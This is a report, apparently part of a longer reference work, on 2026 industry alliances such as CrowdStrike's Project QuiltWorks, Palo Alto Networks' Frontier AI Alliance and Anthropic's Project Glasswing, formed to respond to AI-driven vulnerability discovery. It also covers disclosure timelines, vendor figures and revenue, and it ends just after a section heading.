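# Industry Alliances Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats

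## What AI changed in cyber defence, and who responds

Industry alliances against AI-enabled cyber threats are standing groups of organisations that coordinate their defence against attackers who use artificial intelligence. The members are mostly security vendors, consultancies, AI developers and operators of infrastructure. Some groups call themselves coalitions, consortia or projects, but this report uses "alliance" for all of them. A few are older than today's AI, but many formed after 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws and works out how to exploit them with little human help. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for the general public, as Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported, and offered it only to organisations it chose. Giving a model, or a version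 of it with fewer safeguards, only to users the developer has vetted is called restricted access. Mythos was a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

What an alliance can usefully do depends on where defenders run short, and that is easiest to see by following a single flaw.

### The life of a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use. It passes through five steps: discovery, private report, patch, publication and installation. In October 2026, the later steps took place in public for a pair of related vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. They could let anyone without a password run commands on a web server.

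The PHP flaw was discovered in August. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* credits researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz, who worked with a project of the AI developer OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* credits OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Both may be right if the researchers were running the model. Discovery normally includes some proof that a flaw is real, since a suspicious line of code is often harmless.

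The finder then reports the vulnerability privately to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software, and keeps the details secret for a fixed time, commonly 90 days. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and the period of secrecy is called an embargo. The embargo is meant to give the maintainer time to write a patch, a software change that removes the vulnerability, before attackers learn about it.

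Writing the patch can be the hard part, because the maintainer has to reproduce the problem, judge its severity, and fix it without breaking programs that depend on the old behaviour. According to Tom's Hardware, PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying weakness for two years and had debated a fix that would stay compatible with third-party extensions. The team has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. On the day of the release, the non-profit PHP Foundation appealed for help from organisations that depend on the language (*Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026).

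At publication the maintainer releases the patch and describes the flaw, which receives a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. PHP had planned this for Thursday 22 October, but the embargo broke two days early. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous forum post, leaked screenshots, and a security firm that publicly confirmed the flaws and posted both CVE numbers. The project brought the release forward to 21 October and posted the fixed versions and update instructions in its *News Archive* (2026). Somebody outside the circle had known about the flaws before the embargo broke, because Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use them on 17 October.

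A patch protects only operators who install it, and the notice that alerts them also shows attackers where the flaw was, so operators need to install the patch before attackers exploit the flaw. The head of Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, reported thousands of attack attempts in the ten hours before the release and millions soon after it, though Infosecurity Magazine found no confirmation that any had succeeded. At the time, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported. The web host OVHcloud offers its customers fifteen versions of PHP. OVHcloud's *php2shell* recounts that its engineers adapted the patch themselves for the eight versions that received no official fix, but a small business that runs its own server has no engineers to do this.

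### What changed in 2026

Defenders long assumed that finding flaws was the limiting step. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), a paper that models how the effects of flaws spread through a company's network, explains that under this assumption every additional find helps, because someone can patch the flaw before an attacker uses it. Coordinated disclosure relies on the same assumption, since an embargo works only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. One older estimate put the chance of another person finding it within a year at under 6%. In the PHP case, however, three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two universities. Maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, now ask finders to treat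 any flaw they discover with AI as already public.

The survey also contains the clearest measurement of the change. The CVE catalogue gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, and the share rated "critical" or "high" severity also rose. It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Only 2,290 of the 2026 entries list an AI system as the finder, but that is a minimum because most entries list no tool at all.

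The ability developed gradually before April. Lbath and colleagues date the first systems that could find, prove and fix real flaws without human help to October 2025 at the latest. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by the large AI developers, also places Mythos close to the existing trend on a test of programming skill.

Repair has not sped up to match. The Zero Day Initiative passes outside researchers' findings to software makers and gives the makers 120 days to respond. The median time to a fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016, but this median counts only the flaws that were fixed. When finders sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers, the maintainers fixed between 5 and 26% of them, compared with 58 to 94% for small batches of carefully selected reports. Bulk reporting cannot explain the whole gap, because the programmes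 also differed in what they searched and how good their reports were. Reports from an older automated tool fared about as badly before AI came along, and the change since then is the number of reports.

For the people who receive security reports, the main problem is volume. OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. Of a little over 400 reports in the past year, 43 led to a CVE, a member of the project's staff wrote in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. The others still took an expert's time, sometimes more of it, because proving that a flaw is harmless can be harder than proving that it is harmful. The makers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying people for finding flaws, and Google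 stopped taking submissions to its open-source rewards programme on 1 October, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*. Both blamed invalid reports, many of which came from AI. Invalid reports are a different problem from having too many real flaws to fix, but they take up the time of the same few people.

Operators were also falling behind, and this began before Mythos. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon on flaws that attackers were known to be using. The share that organisations had fully fixed fell from 38% in 2024 to 26% in 2025, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

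However, Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that large firms with early access to Mythos more than doubled their disclosures and still fixed flaws as quickly as before. These firms own the code they search and employ the people who repair it. The shortage of repair seems worst where the finder and the fixer are different parties, and where the fixer is a volunteer or a very small team. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, notes that even Anthropic describes human checking as the slowest step in its own disclosures.

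Attackers can use the same ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in April that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, AISI published results from a much harder test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models took control of a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, without human help or an entry route planted by the designers. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Tom's Hardware credits with the PHP flaws, failed every time, which suggests that finding a dangerous flaw is easier than completing a whole break-in. Several conditions made the test easier, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human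 defenders were watching, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended.

Safeguards and restricted access work only as long as the ability stays with the developers who impose them. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. In April Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before such models caught up. In July AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag at four to seven months, but cautioned that open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos had made. Soon afterwards GLM 5.3, an open-weight model released four months after Anthropic's partners received Mythos, produced working exploits about as often as Mythos in Anthropic's comparison.

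Yet the attack records show no surge so far. The usual gap between a flaw's publication and the first confirmed attack has stayed at a few days since 2022, and Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. Either defenders have absorbed the extra findings, or attackers have not yet used the models widely enough for the effect to appear in the catalogues; Lbath and colleagues say the data cannot settle which. Government agencies are planning for the worse case. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now tells organisations to deal with flaws "within hours, not days", far faster than the median of 43 days.

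### Five jobs for a coordinating body

Any group that wants to help with this can do one or more of five jobs.

An alliance can give its members access to tools, usually a capable model and the computing credit to run it. Anthropic offered its partners $100 million in credit. Access helps members find vulnerabilities faster, but it speeds up repair mainly when they also own the code.

An alliance can share information about attacks under way and flaws that are still secret. The established way to do this is through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), a members' body that circulates threat reports within one sector, such as banking. The value of these reports depends on when they arrive. Amazon spoke publicly about the 17 October attempt on PHP only after the patches were out. A private channel could in principle warn other defenders sooner, but each additional recipient could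 leak the information.

Government cyber agencies can publish guidance, which binds nobody, and they have already published plenty. On 18 June, New Zealand's NCSC released *Frontier AI* (2026), which advises network defenders on managing the expected run of new flaws. Four days later, the cyber agencies of five English-speaking countries issued a joint warning (Muncaster, 2026, *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*). Peter Haigh, the British agency's deputy technology chief, conceded in December that none of the advice was new. For many organisations the obstacle is probably a lack of staff and money, which guidance does not supply.

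It can check reports, write patches and install them as a service, as OVHcloud did for its hosting customers. For large companies, the supplier is often a systems integrator, a consultancy that installs and runs other firms' technology for clients. This work addresses the shortage of repair most directly and is also the easiest to charge for.

An alliance can also press governments for money, rules or fewer rules. An OpenSSL article in Infosecurity Magazine, for example, praises a German state agency that funds open-source projects and calls for more discussion of such funding in Britain.

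### Four kinds of body

The same job means something different depending on who does it. A vendor's partner programme and a membership non-profit differ in who is in charge, though both may call themselves a coalition and display similar company logos.

| Kind of body | Who decides | Who pays | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's partner programme | The vendor, which picks the partners and sets the terms | The vendor, or the partners through fees and purchases | Its partners, by contract; the usual penalty is loss of access |
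| Membership non-profit | A board that answers to the members | Members' dues and sponsors | At most its own members, who can leave |
| Standards body | Expert committees, usually by consensus | Members, buyers of the standards, or a government | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires the standard |
| Regulator | Officials who act under a law | Taxpayers, sometimes the firms it supervises | Every firm within the law's scope |

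Some organisations do not fit neatly into one row. NIST is a US government agency but works mostly like a standards body. The British and New Zealand cyber centres are also state agencies, but private companies may ignore their guidance without penalty. Regulators, by contrast, enforce legal duties with penalties. Since September 2026, for example, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products.

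A programme can also have a vendor-driven agenda, meaning that its choice of problems, remedies or measures favours what its sponsors sell. A company that sells flaw-finding software has a reason to describe the problem as one of finding flaws, even when the maintainers are asking for more people. Its diagnosis may still be right, and it may well know the problem better than an outsider.

### The cases

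Six of the cases that follow come from industry and two from government:

- the Frontier AI Alliance and Project QuiltWorks, which bring together security vendors and consultancies;
- Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme of restricted access to Mythos;
- the open letter of August 2026 and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber;
- the Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chipmaker Nvidia leads;
- the Coalition for Secure AI, which writes guidance;
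- the ISACs and the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure;
- the US government's coordination group for AI and cybersecurity, which is voluntary;
- the Cyber Resilience Act, which is binding.

Four questions apply to each alliance: who founded it, who may join, what it produces, and who checks the results. The last is often the hardest to answer because, as Lbath and colleagues point out, many of the published claims about AI and vulnerabilities come from the organisations that build the systems.

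## Security vendors and consultancies: the Frontier AI Alliance and Project QuiltWorks

Palo Alto Networks, an American security company known for its firewalls, launched the Frontier AI Alliance ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos. Its rival CrowdStrike, whose Falcon platform monitors customers' laptops and servers for signs of attack, launched Project QuiltWorks six days later, on 23 April 2026. In both alliances, a security vendor and large consultancies use frontier AI models to find vulnerabilities in clients' systems, then help fix them.

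The Frontier AI Alliance and Project QuiltWorks are partner programmes run by Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike respectively. The vendor supplies the software and the AI models, to which both companies had early access through the AI developers' own programmes. The consultancies supply staff and existing clients, who pay for the work but are not members of the alliance. CrowdStrike (2026) presented QuiltWorks as "an industry-wide coalition", though its FAQ now describes it as "CrowdStrike-led". Palo Alto described the division of labour more frankly in *The AI Ecosystem Edge* (2026). Its consulting arm, Unit 42, would analyse a client's weaknesses, while partners would repair them and "leverage our product portfolio", so part of the partners' job is to install Palo Alto's products.

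Both vendors urged clients to act quickly. Palo Alto Networks first predicted that attackers would have models like Mythos within six months, according to its *Frontier AI Defense* (2026), but by 13 May it had shortened the forecast to three to five months. The later release of the open-weight model GLM 5.3 fit that forecast fairly well. CrowdStrike's web page makes the stronger claim that the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it has shrunk "from weeks to minutes". The attack records that Lbath and colleagues examined do not show this, though those records measure time from a flaw's publication, not its discovery.

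### Who joined, and why the accounting firms split

The founding partners of Palo Alto Networks' Frontier AI Alliance were Accenture, Deloitte, IBM, NTT DATA and PwC. *Beyond the Frontier* (Palo Alto Networks, 2026) announced that eight more firms joined on 13 May. CrowdStrike started Project QuiltWorks with Accenture, EY, IBM, Kroll and the AI developer OpenAI, and announced eight more partners on 5 May. By mid-May each alliance had thirteen partners, and eight firms belonged to both.

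| In both alliances | Only in the Frontier AI Alliance | Only in Project QuiltWorks |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, Cognizant, HCLTech, IBM, Infosys, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services, Wipro | Deloitte, Kyndryl, McKinsey, Orange Cyberdefense, PwC | Armadin, EY, Kroll, KPMG, OpenAI |

The eight shared members are mostly systems integrators, which can work with either vendor's technology. Mark Hughes, who runs IBM's security consulting business, gave a supportive statement for each launch. In his statement for Palo Alto, he described IBM's tools as "vendor-agnostic". Joining an alliance evidently commits a consultancy to very little, and a company that hires Infosys for this work could end up on either vendor's platform.

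The contracts that consultancies sign separately matter more. In August, NTT DATA, a member of both alliances, signed a three-year agreement with Palo Alto Networks. *Palo Alto Networks and NTT Data target $1B* (Cooney, 2026) reports that the two companies expect up to $1 billion in joint sales by the end of 2029. NTT DATA's engineers will get early access to new Palo Alto features, and the partners will provide more than 2,000 certified staff, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Palo Alto Networks*. NTT DATA nevertheless remained on CrowdStrike's list of partners.

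Of the four largest accounting firms, Deloitte and PwC joined Palo Alto's alliance, and EY and KPMG joined CrowdStrike's. Neither vendor gave a reason in its announcements, but US rules on auditor independence probably explain the choices of EY and PwC. The rules bar an accounting firm from going into business with a company it audits, because it would then have a stake in the results it is supposed to check. Up to the vendors' 2025 annual reports, EY audited Palo Alto and PwC audited CrowdStrike. Unless either vendor has since changed auditors, neither firm could have sold services jointly with the vendor it audited, which left only the other alliance.

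The same rules do not explain the choices of Deloitte or KPMG, which audited neither vendor. In June, CrowdStrike named Deloitte as a partner in AgentWorks, a programme for building AI agents on Falcon, yet Deloitte was still missing from the QuiltWorks list in November. Both firms' choices look commercial, perhaps reflecting an older relationship with one vendor or a wish to avoid offering clients the same package as a direct competitor.

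### What a client buys

CrowdStrike divides an engagement into assessment, scanning, ranking and repair, followed by a report to the client's board. Palo Alto's Unit 42 offers a similar service but scans first and benchmarks the client's defences afterwards.

| Step | Who does it in Project QuiltWorks | Who does it in the Frontier AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | CrowdStrike's and the consultancies' experts | Unit 42, after the scan |
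| AI scanning | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, alongside Falcon | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, under Unit 42's direction |
| Ranking | Specialists in simulated attacks, using data from Falcon | Unit 42, using simulated attacks |
| Repair | Mainly the consultancies | Mainly the consultancies, with Palo Alto's products |
| Board report | Mainly the consultancies | Partners such as PwC advise on governance |

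In the assessment, experts review how the client currently handles vulnerabilities and how many repairs its staff can manage. Repair capacity matters because a company already behind on repairs gains little from a longer list of vulnerabilities.

Scanning is the step that depends on frontier models. They read the client's applications and source code for flaws missed by older scanners, which mostly look for problems already catalogued. Unit 42's models also search for leaked passwords, misconfigurations and forgotten internet-facing machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Palo Alto Networks to run OpenAI cyber models inside customer networks* (2026). Software sends each task to the model that handles it best, and human consultants check the output.

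The firms then rank the findings to decide which deserve attention. The usual severity score, CVSS, measures how bad a flaw is in general, not whether an attacker can reach it in a particular network. A list in order of CVSS would put a critical flaw on a machine with no outside connection above a moderate one on a public login page, though the login page should come first. CrowdStrike's specialists consider whether attackers can exploit the flaw, whether they are exploiting it elsewhere, and how much a break-in would harm the business. Unit 42 simulates the attack to see how far an intruder would get, then ranks the repairs by how many attack routes each would close.

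The consultancies' staff do most of the repair. They can rewrite a client's own code, but when the flaw is in someone else's product, the client usually has to wait for the maker's patch. Until then, the consultants can only limit the damage, for example by blocking access to the affected machine. Michael Isensee, who leads KPMG's American security practice, described fast repair as "potentially disruptive" to a business, which is one reason companies put it off. The final report presents the results in a form directors can act on. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, believes every board is asking its head of security whether the company is exposed, and he built the launch around that question.

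CrowdStrike sells this work as its Frontier AI Readiness and Resilience Service, a 12-month renewable subscription. Customers can pay with Falcon Flex dollars, which are credits drawn from a sum they have committed to spend on CrowdStrike products. A customer with unspent credits can therefore order an assessment without new funding, and can also use credits to buy any Falcon product it wants as a result. Palo Alto first sold its analysis as a single exercise. In September it added a continuous version, sold as an annual subscription and priced according to which AI models the customer selects, as CNA's *Palo Alto Networks unveils AI-powered cybersecurity service using Claude, GPT models* reported.

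Buying everything from one vendor has practical advantages. A vendor that already has sensors on a client's machines can see which machines an attacker could reach, and a client in a hurry saves weeks by not running five tenders. The drawback is that the company that finds and ranks the problems also sells many of the remedies.

Whether the alliances ease the shortage of repair depends on how much labour they add. CrowdStrike counts more than 10,000 certified professionals in its partner network, but it did not say how many are new to this work. QuiltWorks may largely direct people whom the consultancies already employ towards clients who can pay. Automation could help those people serve more clients. Accenture built 27 AI agents on Falcon, and CrowdStrike expects them to let Accenture serve thousands of clients instead of hundreds. The agents assess, rank and report on vulnerabilities and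 arrange temporary protections, but CrowdStrike did not list writing patches among their tasks.

### The insurers

On 28 May CrowdStrike announced that the insurers Coalition, Liberty Mutual and Resilience had joined QuiltWorks, along with the insurance brokers Lockton and Marsh. They contribute data on what attacks cost and help clients estimate their possible losses. In return they get a continuous view of a client's weaknesses, which helps them decide whether to insure it and at what price. CrowdStrike told clients that insurers were "raising the bar" and that QuiltWorks would help clients obtain and keep cover.

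Part of this extends an arrangement from June 2024, when CrowdStrike launched Falcon for Insurability. That program let insurers, including Coalition and Resilience, offer Falcon to their policyholders at preferred rates (CrowdStrike, 2024). The 2026 version adds the frontier AI scan and the consultancies' repair work.

Insurance could give the alliance some influence over companies that have never joined it, because an insurer can refuse cover or charge more to a company without adequate protection. CrowdStrike's announcement did not make Falcon a condition of cover, so for now this is only a possibility.

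The insurers are also the members best placed to find out whether the service works. They lose money when a policyholder suffers a break-in, and they hold claims records for companies that bought an assessment and companies that did not. Comparing the two groups would give far better evidence than anything the vendors have published, provided the comparison allowed for careful companies being more likely to buy. CrowdStrike promised a "continuous feedback loop" that would include claims data, but gave no figures.

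### What the vendors reported

On 5 May CrowdStrike announced that an EY client, one of the hundred largest companies in the United States, had identified "nearly 45 million vulnerabilities" within hours of using QuiltWorks. In June Kurtz told investors that the number was more than 45 million.

The 45 million total is more than 900 times the roughly 48,000 CVEs that CrowdStrike's own page reports were published in 2025 for all the world's software, so it cannot be a count of different flaws. The scan most likely counted each flaw once for every machine on which it appeared. A company with 100,000 computers, each missing the same 450 patches, would have 45 million vulnerabilities on this measure. The scan's speed also fits this explanation, because listing missing patches from an inventory takes hours, while a frontier model would need much longer to examine the code of a company that size.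 Kurtz credited both frontier models and Falcon Exposure Management, a product that tracks weaknesses across a customer's machines. CrowdStrike did not publish a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 45 million could be found only with frontier AI.

The company sensibly concluded from the number that clients must set priorities because they cannot patch everything. But any large network would have a frightening total on this measure, before or after Mythos.

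Palo Alto Networks' early figures measured interest. Its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, told investors on 2 June that more than 1,200 customers had asked to meet the company and that 800 meetings had taken place in six weeks. He said the meetings were "driving conversations across the platform" and that more than 150 customers had shown interest in a recently acquired product for securing AI agents. Unit 42 had briefed more than 1,000 security teams by August and completed more than 100 engagements by late September. If the two groups are comparable, roughly one briefing in ten had led to an engagement.

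Palo Alto Networks reported that Unit 42 found exposures at every customer in those engagements and rated 37% of the exposures as high or critical. Finding exposures at every customer is unsurprising, since almost any large company has some weakness that a determined searcher can find. Palo Alto Networks also reported that more than two in three exposures in third-party applications had no CVE, and that most exposures overall were in software that customers had written themselves.

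These figures are hard to reconcile with Unit 42's statement in August that 36% of all exposures had no CVE. Flaws in a company's private software seldom get a CVE, because the catalogue mainly covers products that other people use. If most exposures were in private software, and two-thirds of the rest had no CVE either, the overall share should be well above 36%. Unit 42 may have changed what it counts, or many of the flaws in private software may have come from outdated public components that do have CVEs. Either way, the share without a CVE is a poor measure of what the AI models add.

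Arora described the models' limits more candidly than the marketing did. Arora told investors that false positives, findings that turn out to be harmless, often reach 25%, and that checking them by hand removes much of the speed gained from automation. Arora also conceded that the models fail at the most complex part of the work and leave gaps in repair. As a remedy, Arora proposed blocking attacks as they pass through the network, which is what Palo Alto's own firewalls do.

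On CrowdStrike's June call with investors, Kurtz gave two examples of assessments leading to sales. He said the EY client with the 45 million vulnerabilities was speeding up its adoption of another Falcon product, which collects a company's security logs and searches them for attacks. He also said a clothing manufacturer was becoming a new customer after a QuiltWorks assessment. Kroll, a risk consultancy that had just replaced a competitor's product with CrowdStrike's, had brought CrowdStrike in to the manufacturer. The two examples show what CrowdStrike wanted its shareholders to value in the alliance, but not how often assessments lead to sales.

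In their launch announcements and earnings remarks, the two companies gave figures for findings, meetings, partners and sales, but not for how many of those findings clients had repaired or how long repairs took before and after an engagement. Either figure would help show whether the alliances are relieving the shortage they were formed to address.

### What the revenue figures can show

CrowdStrike's sales have risen quickly since the launch. The company prefers to measure them by annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of its customers' subscriptions. Net new ARR is the increase in ARR during a quarter.

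| Quarter ending | Net new ARR | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | $265 million | +73% |
| 31 January 2026 | about $330 million, calculated from the totals | not calculated |
| 30 April 2026 | $256 million | +32% |
| 31 July 2026 | $333 million | +51% |
| 31 October 2026 | $419 million | +58% |

When CrowdStrike published its results for the record April quarter, Kurtz listed both the quarter and the QuiltWorks coalition as signs of the company's "AI inflection point". But QuiltWorks launched only a week before the quarter ended, too late to have made much difference. The quarter to July, reported in August, was the first full one with QuiltWorks, and it barely beat the quarter to January, which ended before Mythos was publicly known. That is still a good result, because business software companies usually sell most in the last quarter of their financial year,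 which for CrowdStrike ends in January.

Growth was also fast before the alliance. CrowdStrike reported a rise of 73% for the quarter to October 2025, higher than in any quarter since the launch. Comparison with the previous year probably inflated that figure, because the company was then recovering from a faulty update that had crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024.

CrowdStrike's sales outlook improved in 2026. With its results for the October 2025 quarter, the company had forecast 20% growth in net new ARR for the coming financial year. It raised the forecast to about 28% in June and 34% in August. QuiltWorks could have contributed, but so could the general alarm after Mythos, which would have sent boards to security vendors even without an alliance.

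Falcon Flex is another possible explanation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributes the October quarter's results to customers who consolidated their purchases through Flex. Customers who switch to Flex increase their recurring spending by over 40% on average, according to finanzen.at's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The effects of Flex and the alliance overlap, since clients can pay for a QuiltWorks engagement in Flex credits and may sign up to Flex because of one. CrowdStrike does not report QuiltWorks revenue separately, so to isolate the effect of QuiltWorks, an outsider would need to compare customers who had an assessment with similar customers who did not.

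CrowdStrike earns far more from subscriptions than from professional services, which include consulting. In the quarter to July, subscription revenue grew 27% from a year earlier to $1.4 billion, while professional services revenue grew 7% to $70.6 million. The comparison is rough because CrowdStrike may book part of the QuiltWorks service as a subscription, but it fits Kurtz's account of assessments as a route to selling software.

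### What each alliance has done since August

CrowdStrike has mostly made QuiltWorks larger. In August it opened the programme to small businesses through distributors and managed service providers, which run IT for firms without their own IT staff. Alspach (2026), in *CrowdStrike Expands QuiltWorks Frontier AI Initiative To SMB-Focused Partners*, describes the aim as giving small firms the protection that large enterprises already have. Small firms are the least able to install patches themselves, so this may be the most useful expansion if they can afford it.

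In September CrowdStrike released Falcon IQ, a set of more than 50 AI agents that take over parts of an engagement. The agents produce accounts of how an attack could unfold, priorities for investment and repair plans, according to SC Media's *CrowdStrike launches AI agents for Project QuiltWorks*, but somebody still has to carry out the plans.

Fifteen European partners joined QuiltWorks on 2 November, including Atos, BT and Deutsche Telekom Security. Another, Orange Cyberdefense, already belonged to Palo Alto's alliance, and its arrival raised the number of companies in both groups to nine. At the same time, CrowdStrike introduced a "QuiltWorks Sales Pioneer" accreditation for partners who complete four of its sales qualifications. By then its page showed about 60 partner logos, including that of Zscaler, a network security company that CrowdStrike agreed on 23 November to buy for roughly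 $43.9 billion. The deal still needs regulatory and shareholder approval.

Palo Alto has put less effort into recruiting consultancies and more into new services. It added OpenAI's specialised cyber models to Unit 42's work in August and introduced the continuous service in September. Its most significant step was a separate programme for critical infrastructure, such as power and health care systems.

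### The Frontier AI Critical Defense Program

Hospitals and power plants often cannot patch software quickly, because a patch may require them to stop a machine that has to keep running or to repeat safety tests that take months. On 19 August, Palo Alto Networks launched the Frontier AI Critical Defense Program to protect them in the meantime with virtual patches. These are firewall rules that block attempts to exploit a particular flaw without changing the flawed software.

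The process starts when Palo Alto's own AI tool finds a flaw or a participant reports one privately. Palo Alto writes a rule against it and sends it to customers' firewalls, where it takes effect without a restart. The company hides the details of the flaw because anyone who could read the rule might work out what it guards against. If all goes well, customers are protected before the flaw becomes public, and the software's maker has time to prepare a proper patch.

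The participants are more varied than in the Frontier AI Alliance. They include Anthropic and OpenAI, the equipment makers Mitsubishi Electric and Axis Communications, and EPRI, a non-profit that does research for the energy industry. Two organizations that share information about risks also take part, one of them Health-ISAC, which serves the health care sector, as does Akrites, a Linux Foundation initiative for open-source software. Palo Alto needs early news of flaws from most of these participants, which none of the consultancies could supply on the same scale.

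In *Can Frontier Virtual Patching Close the AI Exposure Gap?*, Montenegro (2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum, considers the programme a credible bridge between discovery and repair. Futurum does business with many technology companies, including those in the article, and Montenegro describes no test of the product. But the assessment is more critical than anything from the two vendors.

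Montenegro points out that Fortinet, Trend Micro and Broadcom have sold virtual patching for years. The supply of undisclosed flaws is new, and its value depends on whether participants share them early enough. A temporary protection can also become permanent if the operator forgets that the flaw is still there, so Montenegro advises buyers to keep a schedule for installing the real patch. Buyers also become more dependent on Palo Alto, since the early protection works only with its equipment and software.

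Over two months, Palo Alto's tool examined 3,915 open-source projects and produced 14,090 automatically validated findings. Only 85 were already public, and nearly 40% had high or critical severity scores. Montenegro notes that far fewer than 14,090 are likely to create an immediate risk, since attackers cannot reach many such flaws in practice.

The projects that maintain the code still have to fix all of those flaws. When it announced the programme, Palo Alto did not state how many it had reported to maintainers or how many they had fixed. At the repair rates that Lbath and colleagues found for bulk reports, some 10,000 or more would remain open. Palo Alto's customers could have firewall rules against the ones that matter. Other users of the software would have to wait for the maintainers to fix a flaw or for another supplier to learn of it.

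## Project Glasswing and restricted access to Anthropic's models

Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike had early access to Mythos because both belonged to Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave the model to organisations it chose. Anthropic announced the programme and the model together in April 2026. Members use Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in software that many others rely on, so that they can fix them before attackers have a model of similar ability.

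The value of a programme like Project Glasswing depends on how much its members fix before their head start ends. Their head start lasted about four months, until the release of the open-weight model GLM 5.3.

### Members and money

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Most make software or equipment that other organisations run, so a fix by one member can protect millions of people outside the programme. More than 40 other organisations, which the announcement does not name, also received the model.

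To show why these organisations needed Mythos, Anthropic described old flaws it had found in well-tested software. One had been in FFmpeg, a video tool built into many other programs, for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting it. FFmpeg's maintainers had patched the flaw before the announcement.

Anthropic promised members up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. When the credits run out, members pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million if it sells the model at a profit, and they introduce members to a product they may keep buying.

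Anthropic gave $2.5 million in cash to two open-source security groups, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, to help maintainers respond to the new conditions. It set aside 25 times that total in credits for use of its model. In August it added a $35 million fund, also in credits, for organisations that patch open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Maintainers still need time to check the patches a model drafts.

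At first, members had to keep their findings within the programme. In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let members share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers or the public if they follow responsible disclosure practices (Quartz, 2026). The earlier rule could have kept a useful warning from a company outside the programme that ran the same software.

### Growth to about 200 members

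On 2 June Anthropic added to the project about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the choice by saying that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model.

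Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the additions brought the total to about 200 and that Anthropic declined to name the new members. The press has reported some of the names. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Anthropic may have good reasons for discretion, since a list of members would show attackers where they might steal access to Mythos. But without one, outsiders cannot check whether the selection follows the stated criterion.

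Anthropic consulted the US government for some weeks before expanding the programme in June. The government is also a user, as the National Security Agency received Mythos through Glasswing, according to a US official cited by GovCon Wire. It can also shut the programme off. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that after an export-control order in June interrupted access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, Anthropic needed the government's permission to restore it to a set of American organisations.

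### Three tiers of access

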